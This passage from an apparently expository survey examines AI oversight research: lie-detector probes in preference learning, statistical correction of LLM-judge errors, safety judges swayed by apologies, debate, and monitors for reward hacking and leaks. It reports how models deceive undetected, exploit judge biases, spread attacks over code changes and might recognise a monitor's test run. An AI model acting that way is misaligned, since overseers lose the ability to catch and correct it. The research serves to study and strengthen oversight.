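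Imitation may have helped because it passed on the gold judge's blind spots, rather than because the gold judge is more capable. The gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, both taught the small judges and evaluated the final models, so a target model that learned to fool a small judge through a shared blind spot would fool the gold judge too. Sharma and colleagues' matched critic and evaluator similarly rewarded the same preferences. Using a different teacher of similar strength would help to distinguish these explanations.

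### A lie detector that improves with the model

Some methods use a detector to decide who should judge an answer. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, tested one called SOLiD, for "scalable oversight via lie detectors", which Chris Cundy and Adam Gleave introduced in 2025. It works as follows:

1. Researchers train a probe on the original model's activations to separate truthful answers from deceptive ones.
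2. The probe reads pairs of answers, one truthful and one deceptive, and flags any that look deceptive.
3. A trusted labeller scores the flagged answers. A cheap labeller, who tends to fall for lies, scores the rest.
4. A reward model learns from the resulting preferences, and the target model trains on its scores.

The researchers simulated both labellers with fixed scores: 1 for a truthful answer, 2 for a lie the probe misses and −1 for a lie it flags. The probability that the truthful answer wins is σ of the difference in scores, which is σ(−1) = 0.27 against a missed lie and σ(2) = 0.88 against a flagged one. If the probe catches a share t of the lies, then

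P(truthful answer wins) = 0.88t + 0.27(1 − t)

This comes to 64% when t is 0.6 and 87% when t is 0.99.

The tests covered Llama 3 models from 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion. The probe reads the target model's activations and the reward model starts from the target model, so both tend to improve as the target model grows. A simple comparison of sizes would therefore mix the effects of a larger target model, a better probe and a better reward model.

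To limit this, Hollinsworth and colleagues adjusted each probe's threshold so that it caught the same share of lies at every model size. In the standard version of SOLiD, wrongly flagging a truthful answer doesn't change that answer's score. With t fixed, the formula therefore gives the same probability for every model, and larger models do not get more accurate labels. The researchers also kept the target models' drift during reinforcement learning close to a fixed amount.

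With t at 0.99, the share of final answers that were deceptive and undetected fell from 34% for the smallest Llama model to 14% for the largest. The trend was robust for Llama when probes caught at least 80% of lies. For Qwen, it was noisier and not significant when probes caught 70% or less.

Probes with the same t can still differ. Those on larger models generally raised fewer false alarms and may have missed different kinds of lies. Larger reward models also learned the cheap labeller's preference for undetected lies more strongly when t was 0.8 or below, which should have made larger target models more deceptive.

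The researchers ran a regression and found that two factors predicted deception in the final model. One was how strongly the reward model preferred undetected lies to honest answers. The other was how often the model itself already deceived without detection after imitation training, before reinforcement learning began. Larger models deceived less after imitation training, which helps explain why they stayed more honest despite their reward models.

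This evidence is observational, and model size affects both factors. Some of the regressions used very few training runs, nine in one case. Training the same target model with labels from probes on models of different sizes would test the probe's contribution more directly.

The trusted labeller added little. In a variant called SOLiD-Defer, every flagged answer gets a score of −1 and no trusted labeller reads it. Both versions left roughly 10% to 20% undetected deception when the probe caught at least 90% of lies. This makes sense when the probe rarely flags honest answers. At a 90% catch rate, the standard probe wrongly flagged 0.3% of honest answers from Llama and 1.9% from Qwen. Probes trained on another dataset, MASK, wrongly flagged 3.7% for Llama and 43% to 67% for Qwen.

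All the lies in this experiment contradicted facts in the conversation, so a model reading the text could spot them. Hollinsworth and colleagues expect such a model to outperform their probes here. They see more use for probes where the text doesn't reveal the lie.

GPT-4o labeled which final answers were deceptive, and its labels matched human labels 86% of the time. An evaluator with that many errors can noticeably change a reported rate.

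### How judge errors change a score

Suppose a judge marks answers as correct or incorrect. Let θ be the true share of correct answers. The judge's sensitivity q₁ is the probability that it accepts a correct answer, and its specificity q₀ is the probability that it rejects an incorrect one. It accepts a share θq₁ of all answers rightly and a share (1 − θ)(1 − q₀) wrongly, so the reported rate p is, on average,

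p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

With a true rate of 60%, a judge with q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.7 gives a score of 0.54 + 0.12 = 66%. A judge with q₁ = q₀ = 0.95 gives 0.57 + 0.02 = 59%. Switching between these judges changes the score by 7 points, even though the answers are identical.

Collecting the terms in θ gives p = (1 − q₀) + θ(q₁ + q₀ − 1), and solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₁ + q₀ − 1)

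This correction gives 60% for both judges (0.36 / 0.6 and 0.54 / 0.9). It requires q₁ + q₀ to be above 1, meaning the judge does better than chance. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to LLM judges.

When researchers compare two methods with the same judge, the term 1 − q₀ cancels, and the measured difference equals the true difference multiplied by q₁ + q₀ − 1. A real gain of 10 points appears as 6 points with the first judge and 9 with the second. The better method still scores higher as long as the judge makes errors at the same rates for both methods.

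But a method can change those rates. If training teaches a model to write wrong answers that look convincing, the first judge's specificity might fall from 0.7 to 0.5. The reported rate would rise from 66% to 74% although the answers were no better. The models that invented a policy to justify refusing affected their judges in a similar way.

Researchers can estimate q₁ and q₀ by having people label some of the answers the judge has scored. These estimates add uncertainty. With m₁ correct and m₀ incorrect answers in the labelled set, and a test set so large that its own sampling error is negligible, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

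[θ²q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁ + (1 − θ)²q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀] / (q₁ + q₀ − 1)²

With 100 labelled answers of each kind and a true rate of 60%, the 95% confidence interval is about ±8 points for the first judge and ±3 for the second. If people labelled 200 test answers directly, without a judge, the interval would be about ±7 points. Researchers would therefore do better to use human labels to score the test answers than to correct the weaker judge.

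Lee, Zeng and colleagues tested seven judges on comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers, and none was accurate enough to beat direct human labelling. On AlpacaEval, however, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough to do so.

The correction still works if the labelled and test sets have different shares of correct answers, but not if the judge's error rates differ between them. Labels collected on a model's answers before training may therefore not be valid for its answers afterwards.

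### Replacing the judge

A newer or larger judge does not always make fewer errors. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax M2 on four datasets of human-labelled judgements. After correction for multiple tests, none of the MiniMax upgrades brought a significant improvement, and the only Qwen3 step that did was from 1.7B to 4B, on two of the four datasets.

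The effect of size also depended on the dataset. From the 1.7B to the 32B version of Qwen3, accuracy rose from 46.3% to 67.8% on LLMBar, whose answer pairs are designed to mislead judges, but fell from 77.9% to 76.9% on PandaLM. Stronger judges were less sensitive to the order of the answers, though the newest MiniMax model still changed 14.7% of its LLMBar verdicts when the researchers swapped the two answers.

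Asking the same judge several times hardly helped, because it kept making the same mistakes. Qwen3-1.7B scored 46.3% on LLMBar with one vote and 48.2% with five.

Pairing a weak judge with a strong one in a debate had a much larger effect. Qwen3-4B gained 24.3 points between the first and last rounds when it debated with GLM-5.1, and the pair reached 89.7%. But GLM-5.1 scored 90.0% alone, so using its verdicts without a debate would have worked just as well. The software also counted any first-round verdict it couldn't parse as a vote for answer A, so some of the apparent gain may come from unreadable verdicts. The researchers kept no record of how often this happened.

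Judges with similar accuracy can still give different scores. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten reasoning models mark 600 answers to very difficult exam questions, using three prompts and two levels of reasoning effort. The judges saw the correct answers, and their marks were right 96.5% of the time on average.

The main difference was in leniency, the share of a judge's errors that come from accepting wrong answers. With the shortest prompt it averaged 81.3%, and with the longest 52.4%. If e is the share of answers the judge marks wrongly and L is its leniency, then

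reported rate − true rate = eL − e(1 − L) = e(2L − 1)

At a 3.5% error rate, the short prompt would make the score about 2.2 points too high and the long prompt only 0.2. Two judges with this same error rate would give scores 7 points apart if one made only lenient errors and the other only strict ones.

Changing a judge's underlying model altered its leniency by 23.2 points on average but its accuracy by only 1.2. On the 47 most ambiguous answers, judges that differed only in their underlying model disagreed 36.5% of the time. Reasoning effort made no significant difference. The lack of effect from reasoning effort doesn't contradict the results with reward judges, because marking an answer against a key takes less reasoning and the answers had not come from training against the judge.

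The accuracy figures may be too high. For 553 of the 600 answers, Vaugrante and Hagendorff used the verdict shared by at least 90% of the judge designs as the correct label, so an error made by nearly all the judges would count as correct.

They also asked the models to rate the toxicity and sentiment of sentences, and compared their ratings with people's. No model was consistently the best. GLM-5.3 ranked first for toxicity with four combinations of prompt and rating scale, but ninth with two others. Changing only the scale moved the average toxicity rating by up to 0.93 points on a range of 1 to 7. Averaging the ratings of three different models reduced the average deviation from people's ratings by 35% for toxicity and 37% for sentiment.

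### Scoring safety

Safety judges can rate an answer as safer just because it contains the usual wording of a refusal. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) gave 11 judges pairs of answers that were identical except that one began with an apology for being unable to respond. The judges should have called each pair a tie, but GPT-4 Turbo favoured the apologetic copy by a net 97 percentage points. Command R disfavoured it by 49 points, and Command R Plus was almost unaffected.

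The effect was smaller when judges compared answers from two different models. Adding apologies to one model's answers changed its win rate by up to 15 points, and swapping the order of the answers changed it by up to 29. These judges date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may be less susceptible. Still, a training method that only taught a model to apologise before complying could appear to make the model safer, by an amount that depends on the judge.

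In most model families, the larger judge agreed with people more often about which answer was safer, but it was not consistently more resistant to misleading wording. A jury of three judges with partly offsetting biases did better than most individual judges, though apologies and answer order still affected it.

Jailbreak tests add another problem, because attackers can try many times. Researchers often count an attack as successful if the judge flags any of the responses as harmful. If N responses are all harmless and the judge's errors are independent, the probability of a false success is

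1 − q₀ᴺ

where q₀ is now the probability that the judge passes a harmless response. Even with q₀ at 0.99, an attack that produces 100 harmless responses has a 63% chance of counting as a success.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four safety judges' verdicts with human labels on jailbreak outputs and finds that the judges' accuracy was often close to chance. People labelled only responses that another judge had already flagged as harmful, so these were harder cases than a typical sample. The results therefore don't give the judges' error rates on all outputs, but they cover the cases that decide whether an attack counts as successful.

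To correct the reported success rates, the researchers multiplied them by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that are really harmful. In one comparison, this moved an attack that samples many responses from the highest success rate to the lowest. For single responses, precision is θq₁/p, where θ is the true share of harmful responses and p is the share the judge flags. Multiplying p by precision gives θq₁, which removes false alarms but does not add back the harmful responses the judge missed. In the earlier example, this would turn the reported 66% into 54%, while the full correction gives 60%.

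The judges were consistently wrong on several of the harmful behaviours tested, even though they agreed almost unanimously, so their agreement was not a reliable sign that they were right.

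## What the cases share and where they differ

Many of the comparisons that made a method look good also changed which models were available. The table below gives the gain that remained when researchers kept the models the same or compared the method with a simpler use of the same auxiliary model. "Unknown" means the study did not include a comparison that could isolate this gain.

| Case | Auxiliary's role | What the original comparison changed | What a better comparison held fixed | Gain that remained |
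|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI feedback (Sharma and colleagues) | Critic | Added a feedback stage and brought in GPT-4 alongside GPT-3.5 | GPT-4, with and without the feedback stage | Little or none |
| Constitutional AI (Bai and colleagues) | Critic | Replaced human harm labels with a model's, made to a different standard | Would need the same labeller without the principles | Unknown |
| Debate about a hidden story (Khan and colleagues) | Debater | Added debaters who could read the story | The same model, as a consultant | 22 of 28 points for model judges, 10 of 28 for people |
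| Debate about a visible answer (Elasky and colleagues, three successful pairings) | Critic | Added a critic better than the judge | The same critic, with its label used directly | −2 to +3 points |
| Self-play debate training (Arnesen and colleagues) | Debater | Trained the debater | Base model, judge and stories | All 4 points |
| Exam questions with a model's help (Bowman and colleagues) | Assistant | Gave people a model to question | The same model, with people copying it whenever they don't know | About zero, by calculation |
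| Monitoring for leaks (Xu) | Monitor | Swapped the underlying model | The same models, with a second run and a rule added | All 39.5 points |
| OwlSight (Yan and colleagues) | Monitor | Compared trained monitors with other models | Would need the same backbones without the training | Unknown |
| Reasoning judges (Liu and colleagues) | Judge | Added written reasoning, learned from a larger judge | Written reasoning without the larger judge's examples | None by the end of training |
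| Lie detector (Hollinsworth and colleagues) | Probe that decides who labels an answer | Enlarged the target, probe and reward model together | The share of lies the probe catches (99%) | Undetected deception still fell from 34% to 14% |

The last column depends on what the method is compared with. Debate about a hidden story keeps most of its gain for model judges when compared with an assigned consultant, but those judges would have scored about 17 points higher if they had copied an honest debater.

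### Four patterns

In some cases the auxiliary model's capability explains nearly all the gain. AI feedback from GPT-4 is the clearest example, because training a model to imitate GPT-4 worked at least as well. Open consultancy also fits, since weak judges were about as accurate as the consultant. The exam questions fit too, except that people also contributed the answers they already knew.

Even when a stronger model clearly does better, capability may not be the only reason. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) compared how well a Gemini monitor and an 8-billion-parameter one distinguished reward hacking from honest failure. Gemini did better, and it also completed 9 of 10 ordinary tasks as an agent, while the small model completed 2. But the two models differ in training data and architecture as well as size, so the paper does not attribute the result to capability alone.

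In other cases, the method works only when the auxiliary model is better than the judge. Elasky and colleagues' critics lost most of their benefit when the judge was the same model, and on tasks without a hidden text, debates between copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro did not help a judge that was also Gemini 1.5 Pro. In these cases we can't divide the gain between the method and the model, because neither produces it alone.

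Access to evidence explains much of the gain in debates about hidden stories, where model judges did best with the debaters' quotes alone. Monitors that read a model's reasoning are also limited by the evidence it contains. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) studied models trained on flawed rewards and replaced a weak monitor, GPT-4.1-mini, with the stronger GPT-5.6 Luna. Two measures of detection rose by only 0.09 and 0.12 on average. On coding tasks, the reasoning sometimes contained a draft solution that the stronger monitor could check. On a judging task, the reasoning rarely mentioned the bias the model was exploiting, and the stronger monitor caught no more cases than the weaker one.

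Finally, the monitor may have the evidence but lack a procedure for using it. Xu separates this from the other causes of failure by splitting a monitor's distance from a perfect score into three parts:

1 − balanced accuracy = (½ − ½TV) + ½(TV − TV_H) + (½ + ½TV_H − balanced accuracy)

TV measures how well the transcripts themselves separate leaks from normal service. TV_H is the most separation a monitor could achieve with what it knows. The terms therefore measure, in order, missing evidence, missing knowledge and unused evidence.

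When leaked values looked exactly like correct ones, the whole 50-point shortfall came from missing evidence. When the leak always showed one particular value that nobody had told the monitor about, the 50-point shortfall came from missing knowledge. When the leaked value was obviously of the wrong type, the monitors had evidence they could have used but didn't, and they fell short by 39.1 points on average. A stronger monitor might know more and use evidence better, but it can't reduce the shortfall that comes from missing evidence.

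More evidence doesn't always help a monitor that has no procedure for using it. Xu cites a 2026 study by Hills, Caspary and Cooper Stickland on attacks spread over several code changes. A monitor that tracked suspicious links between the changes did better than monitors that only saw more of the history. In an ensemble, it cut the share of gradual attacks that went undetected from 93% to 47%.

Telling the monitor what to look for may not be enough either. In *Hacking or Just Failing?*, an agent could raise its score, a completion fraction, by completing extra orders. The Gemini monitor usually noticed this unfamiliar exploit and described it correctly, but did not work out how it affected the score. Giving the monitor a definition of hacking based on an action's effects did not fix this.

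### Is reliance on a strong auxiliary a flaw?

Relying on a stronger auxiliary model is arguably a flaw because overseers of the most capable model will have no stronger helper they can trust. The research organisation FAR.AI raises this problem in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*. Monitors that see only a model's inputs and outputs must be trustworthy and capable enough to supervise it. Recchia and colleagues describe a similar "dependency trap" in which people most want AI help where expert judgement is scarce or unreliable, but need that judgement to know whether the help is any good.

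The opposing argument is that oversight should improve as models do. Khan and colleagues define scalable oversight as "alignment methods that scale with model capability", so they hope to find gains that grow with the debater's ability. Stronger debaters did make their judges more accurate, but stronger consultants made them less accurate. Hollinsworth and colleagues set a lower bar for their lie detector, requiring only that deception not increase as the target model grows.

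I think the disagreement depends largely on where the help comes from.

The objection applies most strongly to pipelines that use a more capable model, such as GPT-4, as the critic. It applies less to debate and probes, which rely on the target model itself and can improve as it does.

That help may still not keep pace with the system being overseen. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Saunders and colleagues, in which larger models became better critics but also wrote answers that were harder to critique. They also cite a 2025 comparison of four oversight games by Engels and colleagues, including debate and a search for backdoors in code. Debate had the highest success rate at a fixed gap in ability, but success fell in every game as the overseen system grew stronger. A critic copied from the target could also be dishonest, and none of these capability measurements would reveal that.

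A company that only wants to monitor its current coding agents has less reason to care how much of a monitor's accuracy comes from the rubric and how much from the models, because it can choose a monitor by cost and overall accuracy. Apollo Research found that averaging the scores of two cheap models often beat a single run of an expensive one. The cheap pair it recommends costs about 4.4 cents per trajectory, compared with 42 cents for Claude Opus 4.8 with extended thinking.

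But the company can't tell from the total effect whether a simpler system would do as well, as imitation did in the experiments with GPT-4's feedback.

### Three separate questions

People who disagree about capability dependence are often answering different questions. The total gain, y(on, strong) − y(off, weak), shows whether a system works now, while y(on, strong) − y(off, strong) shows whether the method adds anything. Neither difference shows whether the system will work when the target is the strongest model available, because both can rely on an auxiliary stronger than the target, which will no longer exist.

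| Case | Does it work now? | Does the method add anything? | Will it work on the strongest model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 feedback for small models | Yes, for following instructions | Little beyond imitating GPT-4 | This result gives no reason to expect it |
| A critic for visible answers | Yes, in three of five pairings on code and puzzles | Little beyond the critic's own label | Unknown, since the judge may fall too far behind |
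| A second run to detect leaks | Yes, in tests | Yes | Plausibly, if the fault appears in both runs |

The leak monitor has the best prospects because comparing two values takes little ability. But it might fail on a model that misbehaves on purpose, since a capable model could recognise the second run as a test and behave the same way in both runs.

### How often safety research needs frontier models

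A 2026 survey posted on the forum LessWrong measured how much AI safety research depends on frontier models, meaning the most capable ones at the time. It covered 521 papers and blog posts from 2019 to 2025, collected using three annual reviews of the field. GPT-5.6 Sol scored how much each item's central result depended on frontier capability or access, but left 44 unscored for lack of evidence.

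| Score | Meaning | Share of the 477 scored |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The result did not depend on access to AI models | 12.4% |
| 2 | Models behind the frontier were enough | 52.0% |
| 3 | Stronger models improved the work, but weaker ones also showed the main result | 32.9% |
| 4 | The result needed frontier capability or access | 2.7% |

To score 4, a paper had to use a frontier model and contain evidence that a weaker model would not have worked. Among the most cited quarter of papers, 7.3% scored 4 and 47.9% scored 3. Control and monitoring had the highest rate of 4s of any subfield, at 8.9%, perhaps because a model too weak to evade a monitor can't test it properly.

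The 2.7% of papers scoring 4 is a more robust figure than the 32.9% scoring 3. When the author rescored 100 papers with rubrics that leaned in opposite directions, the share scoring 4 stayed between 0% and 5%, while the share scoring 3 ranged from 30% to 40%. The author also scored ten papers by hand and agreed with the model on only five. The other five scores differed by one point, and the model's was higher in four. The model tended to give a 3 whenever scale brought a measured improvement, such as a larger judge agreeing more often with people, so 32.9% is probably too high. None of the ten papers scored 4, so the hand check did not cover that category.

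The survey also can't include unpublished work inside AI companies, where dependence on frontier models may be most common. It describes what researchers published, so it can't show how much safety research would have slowed without better models.

Needing a capable model is also different from crediting a method with a gain that came from the model's capability. A paper that trains a 1-billion-parameter model with help from a 70-billion-parameter critic, both years behind the frontier, could score 2 even if the critic's ability explained the whole improvement. A paper could also score 4 because it needed a frontier model, yet still separate the method's effect from the model's. The risk of misattribution depends on the capability gap between the models in the study, which the survey did not measure.

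*Safetywashing* (2024) comes closer to measuring misattribution. It compared safety benchmarks with general capability across dozens of models and found that scores on many safety benchmarks were highly correlated with both capability and training compute. Developers could therefore present an ordinary capability improvement as progress on safety. But the paper concerns the capability of the models being tested. It doesn't cover gains from an auxiliary model, which can raise a safety score even when the target model stays the same.

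## Control conditions and what each rules out

Many of the studies above would have been easier to interpret with one more condition, and often the researchers already had the data for it. Eight controls cover most of the ways an auxiliary model can produce a gain that seems to come from the method, though few studies need all eight.

### The auxiliary alone

This control scores the auxiliary's own answer or label as the final result, with no judge or procedure in between. The auxiliary should get the same evidence as in the full method and a prompt tuned with similar care, since a poor prompt makes the method look better than it is. If the method scores no higher than this control, its accuracy could come entirely from copying the auxiliary. The control needs at most one extra call per item, and none when the auxiliary has already taken a position, as the critics in Elasky and colleagues'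 paper had.

In safety work, this comparison can't settle whether a method is useful, because an auxiliary model can be accurate without being trustworthy. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) illustrates this with an imaginary protocol, OpenTrust, in which a strong model picks an answer and the judge always believes it. Because current models are mostly truthful, OpenTrust would score higher than real protocols with weak judges, even though it contains no oversight.

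If an auxiliary answers 95% of questions correctly and lies on the other 5%, where it has something to gain, a judge who copies it scores 95% but catches none of the lies. A second judge who catches 60% of the lies but rejects 8% of the true answers scores only 90.4% (0.95 × 0.92 + 0.05 × 0.6). An overseer worried about the lies might still prefer the second judge, and splitting the results by whether the auxiliary was right would show this judge's advantage on the lies.

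### The auxiliary in its simplest use

Researchers who use a strong model in an elaborate procedure should also test the most obvious way of using it, to see whether the procedure adds anything. For a critic that labels training pairs, this usually means training the target model to imitate the critic's own answers, the control that weakened the case for GPT-4's feedback in Sharma and colleagues' study. For a monitor, it might mean using a short prompt that names the behaviour to look for. The control requires another training run or another pass over the test set.

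A simple baseline can mislead when it is prepared with less care than the method it is compared with. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found an example in work on self-correction, where a model reviews and rewrites its own output. On a writing task with required words, self-correction raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1, but the original request had left out instructions that appeared in the feedback prompt. When the request included those instructions, a single answer scored 81.8, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1.

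An undertuned baseline can cause the same problem when there is no auxiliary model. Gradient routing is a training method that masks a network's updates so that particular data change only chosen parts of the network. The paper that introduced it included an experiment meant to model scalable oversight, in which an agent moves around a 5-by-5 grid until it reaches a diamond or a ghost. The diamond always earns +1. The ghost earns −1 in the small share of episodes that are supervised and +1 in the rest. The agent can see whether an episode is supervised, so it can learn to avoid the ghost only in supervised episodes. Gradient routing did better than ordinary reinforcement learning and data filtering.

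Researchers who reproduced the experiment noticed that ordinary reinforcement learning improved at first and then got worse, as the agent learned to exploit the unsupervised episodes. They held some of the supervised episodes out of training and kept the version of the agent that scored best on them. If 1% of episodes were supervised, for example, half of those could be used for training and half for this check. With this standard precaution, called early stopping, ordinary reinforcement learning did about as well as gradient routing at most levels of supervision. Much of gradient routing's original advantage had apparently come from training ordinary reinforcement learning for too long.

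The evidence has some gaps. In one comparison at 1% supervision, with eight runs per method, early stopping did slightly worse than gradient routing because ordinary training never reached gradient routing's peak. For the comparison across supervision levels, the researchers read gradient routing's scores off a published graph. Early stopping also needs held-out episodes that resemble the ones the agent will face later, which is easy on a small grid but much harder elsewhere.

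The same researchers objected to calling the experiment scalable oversight because nothing in it helps a person judge difficult work. The agent gets a few completely reliable rewards, which debate and weak-to-strong training do not assume. If such rewards exist, another obvious baseline is to train a reward model on the supervised episodes and use it to score the rest. A simple baseline should have access to every resource the method has, including any reliable labels.

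### The same auxiliary in every condition

When every condition uses the same version of the auxiliary model, with the same settings and evidence, a better model in one condition can't explain the result. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) used a frozen Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge in both of its conditions. The judge rewarded a stronger Flash-class model on mathematics tasks, either directly or after a debate with a critic. The directly rewarded model quickly learned to exploit the judge. With debate, the judge stayed accurate throughout training, and the best accuracy on held-out problems recovered 45% of the performance gap. The shared judge can't explain this difference, but the critic could, since only the debate condition had one.

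The effect of an uncontrolled change of model is hard to predict. *Judging the Judges* (2026) trained one small model with rewards from five different judges that shared a rubric, and the model's accuracy on graduate-level science questions ranged from 34.5% to 40.6% depending on the judge. By contrast, *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying and colleagues, 2026) found that the choice of judge mattered far less than the checklist when judges graded fixed security reports. A report had to meet every item on the checklist to pass. Correct reports passed 96% to 98% of the time with hand-written checklists and 2% to 8% with model-written ones, mostly because the model-written ones included requirements that weren't in the task. Switching between three Claude judges changed these rates by only a few points. However, the judges came from one family, and no model was being trained against them.

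The procedure can change even when the written method stays the same. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, gave one list of principles to an LLM judge and also took a simple majority vote over the principles, each applied separately. The two agreed on only 73% of comparisons. A result obtained with one constitution and one model should therefore be attributed to that combination. Using the same auxiliary model throughout requires little beyond recording exact versions and settings, but it doesn't show whether the method would still help if the auxiliary were weaker or stronger.

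### The active part removed

To test whether a method's content matters, researchers can hold the auxiliary model, number of calls and text length fixed, and remove only the part that is supposed to improve safety. They can delete a constitution's principles, shuffle them between prompts, or drop the rebuttals from a debate. This rules out the explanation that any longer prompt or second look would have helped as much.

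When a method supplies feedback, replacing the feedback with a placebo is a better control than deleting it, because deletion also shortens the prompt. *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026) gives a model feedback on which software faults its earlier tests detected. The placebo keeps the same template, number of rounds, amount of history and number of detected faults, but assigns the tests and faults at random.

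*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) used a placebo in an experiment where five copies of Llama 3.1 8B had to choose between four candidates. All five copies received evidence favouring a wrong candidate. The evidence for the right one was split between them, so they could find the answer only by combining their evidence.

| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One copy with all the evidence | 92.5% |
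| Guessing | 25.0% |
| Discussion with messages taken from other questions | 24.8% |
| Real discussion | 18.2% |
| Vote over 30 independent answers | 1.0% |

Real discussion beat voting by 17 points using almost the same number of tokens, but irrelevant messages did even better, so the gain over voting is not strong evidence that the copies shared their information. About 79% of first answers named the wrong candidate, so voting mostly confirmed the error. When a copy and its four peers all named that candidate, it changed its answer 4% of the time in real discussion and 63% of the time with irrelevant messages. Disrupting the consensus was enough to beat voting. The irrelevant messages used 48% more tokens than real discussion, so the comparison between those two is rough.

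Removing the active part can also make a useful component look worthless. In *C2* (2026), a Qwen3 model that checked answers was 61.0% accurate without a rubric and 62.4% accurate with model-written rubrics. But good rubrics raised accuracy to 74.7% and bad ones lowered it to 49.3%, so the average concealed two large, opposite effects. GPT-5 had sorted the rubrics partly by how well they separated the better answer from the worse one, which probably exaggerates the spread. A placebo that lowers the model's accuracy can make the real method look better than it is. Running both a placebo and a plain deletion helps detect this. Each takes about as much compute as repeating the full condition, which is a little for prompts but a lot for training.

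### An auxiliary no stronger than the target

Replacing the auxiliary with a copy of the target model, or with a weaker model, prevents the target from acquiring abilities it lacked. It also makes the experiment more like real oversight. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind expects developers to hand much of the work to cheap AI judges that will typically be weaker than the systems they oversee.

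Researchers need to compare the models on the task the auxiliary performs. A model that solves fewer problems may still be better at checking solutions, and a model of the same size may have had better training, as Lee and colleagues' instruction-tuned labeller had. A copy of the target used as the auxiliary may miss the same errors as the target or conceal its misbehaviour.

A gain under this control, which uses a smaller auxiliary model, is strong evidence for the method. A failure is harder to interpret, since the auxiliary may have been too weak for its role, as early model debaters seem to have been. Running the smaller model usually costs less than running the original condition, and most of the expense is in measuring the capability gap.

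### Matched compute

Methods that use several models usually make more calls than their baselines, and extra calls can help even when the models never interact. A matched-compute control gives the baseline the same budget. For questions with short answers, the usual version is majority voting, where one model answers several times and the most common answer is selected.

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023) introduced the best-known case, multi-agent debate, in which several copies of a model answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) distinguishes this use of debate, which aims at a better joint answer, from debate for oversight.

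Huang and colleagues repeated the 2023 experiment with the original prompts and three copies of GPT-3.5. They used all 1,319 problems in GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, instead of 100.

| Responses used | Majority vote | Multi-agent debate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 82.5% | – |
| 6 | 85.3% | 83.2% |
| 9 | 88.2% | 83.0% |

Debate improved on a single answer, which scored 76.7%. It also slightly beat the 2023 paper's control, a vote among three responses, one for each agent. But when debate and voting each used nine responses, voting scored 5.2 points higher.

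Newer models show much the same pattern. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) tested 23 open models with three agents and three rounds. Debate beat a single answer by 3 to 7 points on the three tests with room for improvement, but a vote of nine matched debate on two of them and beat it by 2.3 points on the third. One exception is *MADIAVE* (2025), where GPT-4o had ten calls to infer unstated product attributes, and debate scored 87.9% against 86.7% for a vote.

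Equal numbers of responses don't mean equal computation, because debaters also read each other's messages. In Ferreira and colleagues' tests, debate used 3.4 times as many tokens as the vote. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi calculates how many independent answers would cost as many tokens as a debate between K agents over T rounds:

k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

The first term counts the agents' own responses, and the second counts the messages they read from the previous round, weighted by r. Here r is the reply's share of the tokens in one independent answer. If the prompt and reply are equally long, r is 0.5, and three agents debating for three rounds use as many tokens as 9 + 6 = 15 independent answers.

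A baseline can be useful without using exactly as much of the chosen resource as the method. If the method loses to a baseline that used the same amount or less, its extra complexity brought no gain over what that amount could already achieve. To claim a gain, researchers need to compare the method with a baseline that used at least as much. In an audit of nine studies, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found 123 comparisons in which a multi-agent system beat a single answer, and in 53 of them the lead disappeared against a vote or similar baseline. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so this share may not be typical.

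Voting sometimes requires no extra model runs. *Debate or Vote* (2025) treats it as a debate with no rounds of discussion, so the vote can be taken from the agents' first answers. Where no such answers exist, the control takes about as much compute as the method. For longer outputs, such as computer code, researchers can generate fresh attempts and test them. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026) did this with small coding models, and no type of feedback it tested beat blind resampling on the same budget.

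Technical faults can distort the comparison between debate and voting. Ferreira and colleagues found that some debate transcripts were longer than the models' context windows, the maximum length of text they can read, but had produced no error. Fixing this moved debate from 1.8 points behind voting to level with it. Voting is also a poor safeguard against deception, since copies of an untrusted model may all vote for the same lie. In oversight experiments, it can make more sense to give the extra computation to the judge.

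### Results split by whether the auxiliary was right

With an answer key, researchers can report the method's accuracy separately for items the auxiliary got right and items it got wrong. This distinguishes over-reliance (deferring to the auxiliary when it is wrong) from under-reliance (ignoring it when it is right). Shi and colleagues note that both can harm a team's performance. The comparison needs no new runs, but a strong auxiliary leaves few wrong answers to analyse.

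The auxiliary's mistakes tend to fall on hard questions, so it is normal for a judge to be less accurate where the auxiliary is wrong, even if the judge never defers to it. Honest mistakes are also an imperfect proxy for lies, because a deceptive model could choose the questions on which its judge is weakest. Researchers can partly address this by instructing the auxiliary to defend wrong answers on questions it would normally get right.

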